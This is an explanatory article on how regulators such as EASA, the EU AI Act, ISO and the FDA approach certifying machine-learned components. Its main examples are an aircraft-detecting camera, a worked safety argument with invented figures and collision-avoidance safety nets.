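An applicant first declares the operating domain of the whole system, such as daylight flight below 10,000 feet. It then declares a more detailed domain for the learned component, which for a camera system might add limits on brightness and on blur from vibration. The detailed domain determines which data the applicant has to collect.

The applicant also writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling procedure and protection against corruption. The applicant needs three separate data sets: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the model (the validation set) and one for the final test. In safety-related uses, no item in the test set may appear in the other two. EASA warns that a team that changes the model after seeing the test results may need a new test set. The statistical guarantee behind a test score depends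 on keeping the test data separate in this way.

The data must be complete and representative, but one test set can rarely be both. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, each covering a small range of every parameter, and counting the examples in each box. Representative data include each condition in proportion to how often it occurs in real use, so the boxes for rare conditions are almost empty.

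Suppose a team spreads 15,000 test images evenly over 1,000 boxes, so that each box has 15. Even if the model gets all 15 right in a box, its error rate there could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The average over all the boxes also no longer estimates the error rate in service, because rare conditions count as much as common ones. Engineers can correct the average by weighting each box by how often it occurs in flight, but EASA says reliable information about those frequencies is one of the hardest things to get.

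### Seven objectives and no pass mark

The paper lists numbered objectives for each stage of the work. The ones below cover most of the measurable qualities of a trained model.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give generalisation bounds in numbers | A limit on the gap between errors in development and errors in operation |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model on the test set | Error rates, which go into the system's safety assessment |
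| LM-10 | Verify the model against its requirements | Tests that cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the training method | Retraining with altered data or different starting values |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model across the domain | Tests with sensor noise, in normal and rare conditions |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Tests with fog or snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs |
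| LM-14 | Check the bounds from LM-04 on the test set | A record that the bounds held |

LM-11 addresses the problem that a retrained model can have the same test score but behave differently elsewhere. LM-10 partly restores traceability by linking each requirement to a test, but it doesn't link requirements to parameters.

For LM-04, EASA admits that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It therefore accepts bounds that come from a large test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. This is practical, but it makes LM-14 nearly redundant for those applicants, because they would be checking a bound against the same data that produced it.

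None of the seven objectives has a pass mark. EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels for measures such as stability and robustness, because those levels depend on the use. Applicants have to derive them from the safety assessment, which starts with the effect of a failure on the aircraft and works back to the component.

EASA sets some fixed limits. At first it will accept a component trained by supervised learning only if nothing in it needs assurance level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous effects. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, the limit is level D. Applicants must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, because a test score is valid only while the model stays unchanged.

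The finished model usually runs on a different computer from the one that trained it, often with rounded parameters. EASA therefore asks applicants to measure performance again on the converted model and explain any difference.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA has since begun to turn the paper into rules. According to EASA's (2026) summary for Asia-Pacific regulators, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

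In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that this proposal contains general requirements for all of aviation and a second will connect them to existing aviation regulations. The proposal keeps the early limit on criticality and the ban on learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a documented change process, while operators monitor performance for deterioration. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

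The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable on board aircraft if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied literally, this standard would rule out most neural networks. EASA is more permissive. In its concept paper, it accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the black box, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

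On 3 June 2026 the agency also published a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. EASA (2026) said the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. It also covers systems that operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

The draft also changes the objective on generalisation bounds. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applicants would give one bound in advance and separately verify the model's generalisation afterwards. This removes the overlap between LM-04 and LM-14. But the advance bound would still be too loose for large networks, so EASA will need either tighter bounds or some flexibility about that requirement.

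Industry is writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025. At a meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), issued that June, still listed the standard as under development. The EUROCAE working group plans to publish supporting information for the standard by mid-2027.

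The standard matters because EASA says what applicants must show but mostly doesn't say how to show it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidance specified the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. They also wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

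### PilotEye and the first approval

No learned component appears to have been certified for a cockpit yet. The best-known candidate is PilotEye, a camera system for light aircraft from the American avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean. It looks for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their positions. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA validating the application at the same time. The companies wanted level C approval. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* says that, if approved, PilotEye would be the first certified cockpit application with a machine-learned component.

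The expected date has moved several times. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. Later in 2025, Sampson reported that the company's first product would reach the market at the end of that year. Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri the same summer that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA.

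The delay has occurred despite industry interest. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) mentions more than a dozen companies working on cockpit products that involve AI. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI already supports many airline operations, but describes safety-critical roles as a different engineering problem. Researchers have shown that conventional assurance methods can work for some learned systems up to level C, such as one that classifies runway signs, although a research demonstration does not amount to approval.

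Flight testing can supply only part of the evidence. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, at two miles, and that Avidyne had flown the system for hundreds of hours. By the zero-failure rule, 500 hours without a failure would show only that failures occur less often than about once in 170 hours. Most of the case for such a system therefore has to come from recorded data and the design around the model.

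### A safety argument for an aircraft detector

The safety argument below uses invented figures and is for an imaginary system like PilotEye. The system uses a camera on a light aircraft to look for other aircraft and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do.

Two aircraft that approach head-on at 120 knots each will cover two miles in 26 seconds. If the pilot needs 13 seconds to look, decide and turn, the alert must come while the other aircraft is still at least a mile away. The top claim is:

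*Within the declared domain, the system silently misses at most 3 percent of approaching aircraft.*

In a silent miss, the pilot gets neither an alert in time nor a notice that detection is unavailable. The claim is about encounters rather than images because a camera takes hundreds of similar images in one encounter. Four other claims support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
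| Data: the test encounters are like those in service | Flight records, a comparison with air traffic data, and separate flights for training and testing | 1,000 encounters, each from a different flight |
| Accuracy: alerts usually come in time | Alerts compared with the recorded tracks of both aircraft | 970 alerts in time and 30 misses |
| Robustness: ordinary disturbances do little harm | The same recordings with added camera noise, vibration blur or dead pixels | At most 34 misses with any of them |
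| Warning of failure: the pilot learns when detection is unreliable | A hand-written monitor of brightness, blur and lens blockage, tested inside and outside the domain | A notice before 12 of the 30 misses |

The monitor gave notice before 12 of the 30 misses, so 18 were silent, or 1.8 percent of encounters. The 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 2.7 percent. If the worst disturbance raised the number of silent misses to 20, the upper limit would be about 2.9 percent, and the top claim would still hold. The argument also needs a limit on false alerts and unnecessary notices.

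Whether 3 percent is good enough depends on what the system does. Suppose a pilot without it would fail to see 40 percent of approaching aircraft in time. If the pilot's misses are unrelated to the camera's, both will miss about 0.7 percent of aircraft, which is 40 percent of the 1.8 percent that the camera silently misses. If the pilot also misses every aircraft that the camera silently misses, the figure is 1.8 percent. The second figure is more realistic, since some aircraft, such as a white glider in front of a cloud, are hard for both to see, but either would be a great improvement. The benefit shrinks if pilots come to trust the system and look out of the window less. EASA lists such over-trust among the problems that developers have to address.

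The same model would be unacceptable in an aircraft with nobody watching for other aircraft. If another aircraft appears on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, a silent-miss rate of 1.8 percent would leave 1.8 encounters unhandled per million hours, which is 1,800 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

The remaining unproved assumption is in the data claim. A test team can count a miss only if it knows the other aircraft was there. This is easy for aircraft that broadcast their positions. For gliders and drones that don't, the team mostly has to arrange encounters, with a cooperating pilot and a GPS recorder. Nobody can show that these arranged encounters are a random sample of the surprises pilots will meet, and surprises are the main reason to install the camera.

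Such an error could stay hidden for a long time. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a white glider, a random test of 1,000 encounters has a 37 percent chance of including none. Missing every white glider would lower the system's national accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but at an airfield shared with a gliding club, the system might miss most of the traffic. The developer could exclude such airfields from the domain or arrange extra tests, but only after someone had thought of gliders.

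### Giving the model a lesser role

Engineers can reduce their dependence on this assumption by giving the model less authority. The EASA concept paper classifies systems by how much they do without a person. A Level 1 system, such as a camera that only alerts the pilot, assists people, who make and carry out every decision. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and either a person monitors it from a distance or nobody does.

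Restricting a model to giving advice helps only if the person can realistically catch its mistakes. EASA's 2026 summary warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot can check an alert by looking in the direction it indicates, but when the model misses an aircraft, there is no alert to check. Oversight therefore catches false alarms much better than misses.

Designers can also surround the model with conventional equipment, which engineers can assure in the usual way. A hand-written monitor can switch the detector off in poor light. Software can also compare the camera's detections with the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. If the camera repeatedly fails to detect an aircraft that is broadcasting from a mile ahead, something is wrong with it. This check provides evidence throughout the system's life, but only for aircraft that the pilot could have found on a traffic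 display anyway.

A complete check of the output would make the model's opacity almost irrelevant. EASA similarly holds that an AI tool that aviation organisations use in their own work may need no approval if people independently verify everything it produces. Most learned components have no complete check, but researchers can build one for collision avoidance.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

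ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from very large tables. A safety net replaces such a table with a neural network and a smaller table that corrects the network's known mistakes.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. They trained networks with 2 to 7 layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, repeating each design five times.

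The network was trained and tested on the same grid of possible encounters. This would normally be a serious error, but it was reasonable here because the network only had to memorise a finite table. ReLU networks with three to five layers and 50 to 100 units per layer worked best.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the grid | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
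| Mistakes to store (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored mistakes | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

One MiB is slightly more than a million bytes. Both systems would fit in the memory of a current flight computer, which may have 512 megabytes. On a desktop computer, both produced a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

The most useful result for certification is that safety no longer depends on the quality of the network. A worse network makes more mistakes, so the table of exceptions gets bigger, but the combined system still gives the right answer at every grid point. The researchers argue that this meets the objective on generalisation bounds, with a gap of exactly zero, and the objective on requirements, by checking every possible case. Their argument seems right within the grid.

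The claimed saving in memory is less convincing because the researchers compare their simplified systems with a table of at least 4 GiB (about 4,000 MiB) for a much more detailed version of ACAS X. In the simplified systems, each grid point needs only one piece of advice, which fits in a single byte. A plain list of the right answers would therefore take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing or descending. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets that would replace them. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage could shrink the larger safety net to 20 MiB, and the method may save memory on a bigger problem, but these experiments don't establish that.

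The guarantee doesn't cover encounters that fall between grid points. The system rounds these encounters to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points. An earlier safety net used mathematical proof to cover the space between points, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds. The new study also fixes speeds, at 200 feet per second for both aircraft in the turning system. The researchers estimate that the full version for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

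Finally, a safety net reproduces any mistake in the original table. Engineers can review that table because it comes from an explicit model of how aircraft move and how heavily to penalize a collision, but they have no such table for camera images.

### What other regulators ask

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Providers choose the measures and declare the levels they achieve in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through backup systems, much as aviation does. The Act also permits systems that keep learning after sale, as long as providers reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

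The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The EU's "digital omnibus", which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, EASA, which wrote NPA 2025-07 to carry the Act's requirements, including Article 15, into aviation rules.

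In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers derive requirements for the AI component and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, then write a safety argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification leaves developers to set the target values for accuracy and robustness. An older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. This target covers a chip that breaks, but not a model that fails to recognise a pedestrian while running on a working chip.

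The US Food and Drug Administration has gone furthest in allowing approved systems to change. Under a December 2022 law, it can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer proposes the pass marks for the tests and the agency reviews them, so no single pass mark applies to every device, but the manufacturer must meet those in its plan.

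For example, the maker of a model that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could allow a new version into hospitals only if it finds at least 87 percent of diseased eyes in a fixed test, with no more false alarms than before.

Repeated updates make such a test easier to pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer tries ten retrained versions that are all slightly too inaccurate, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing anyway. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is 40 percent. A good plan has to limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence with each attempt, and it needs fresh test data.
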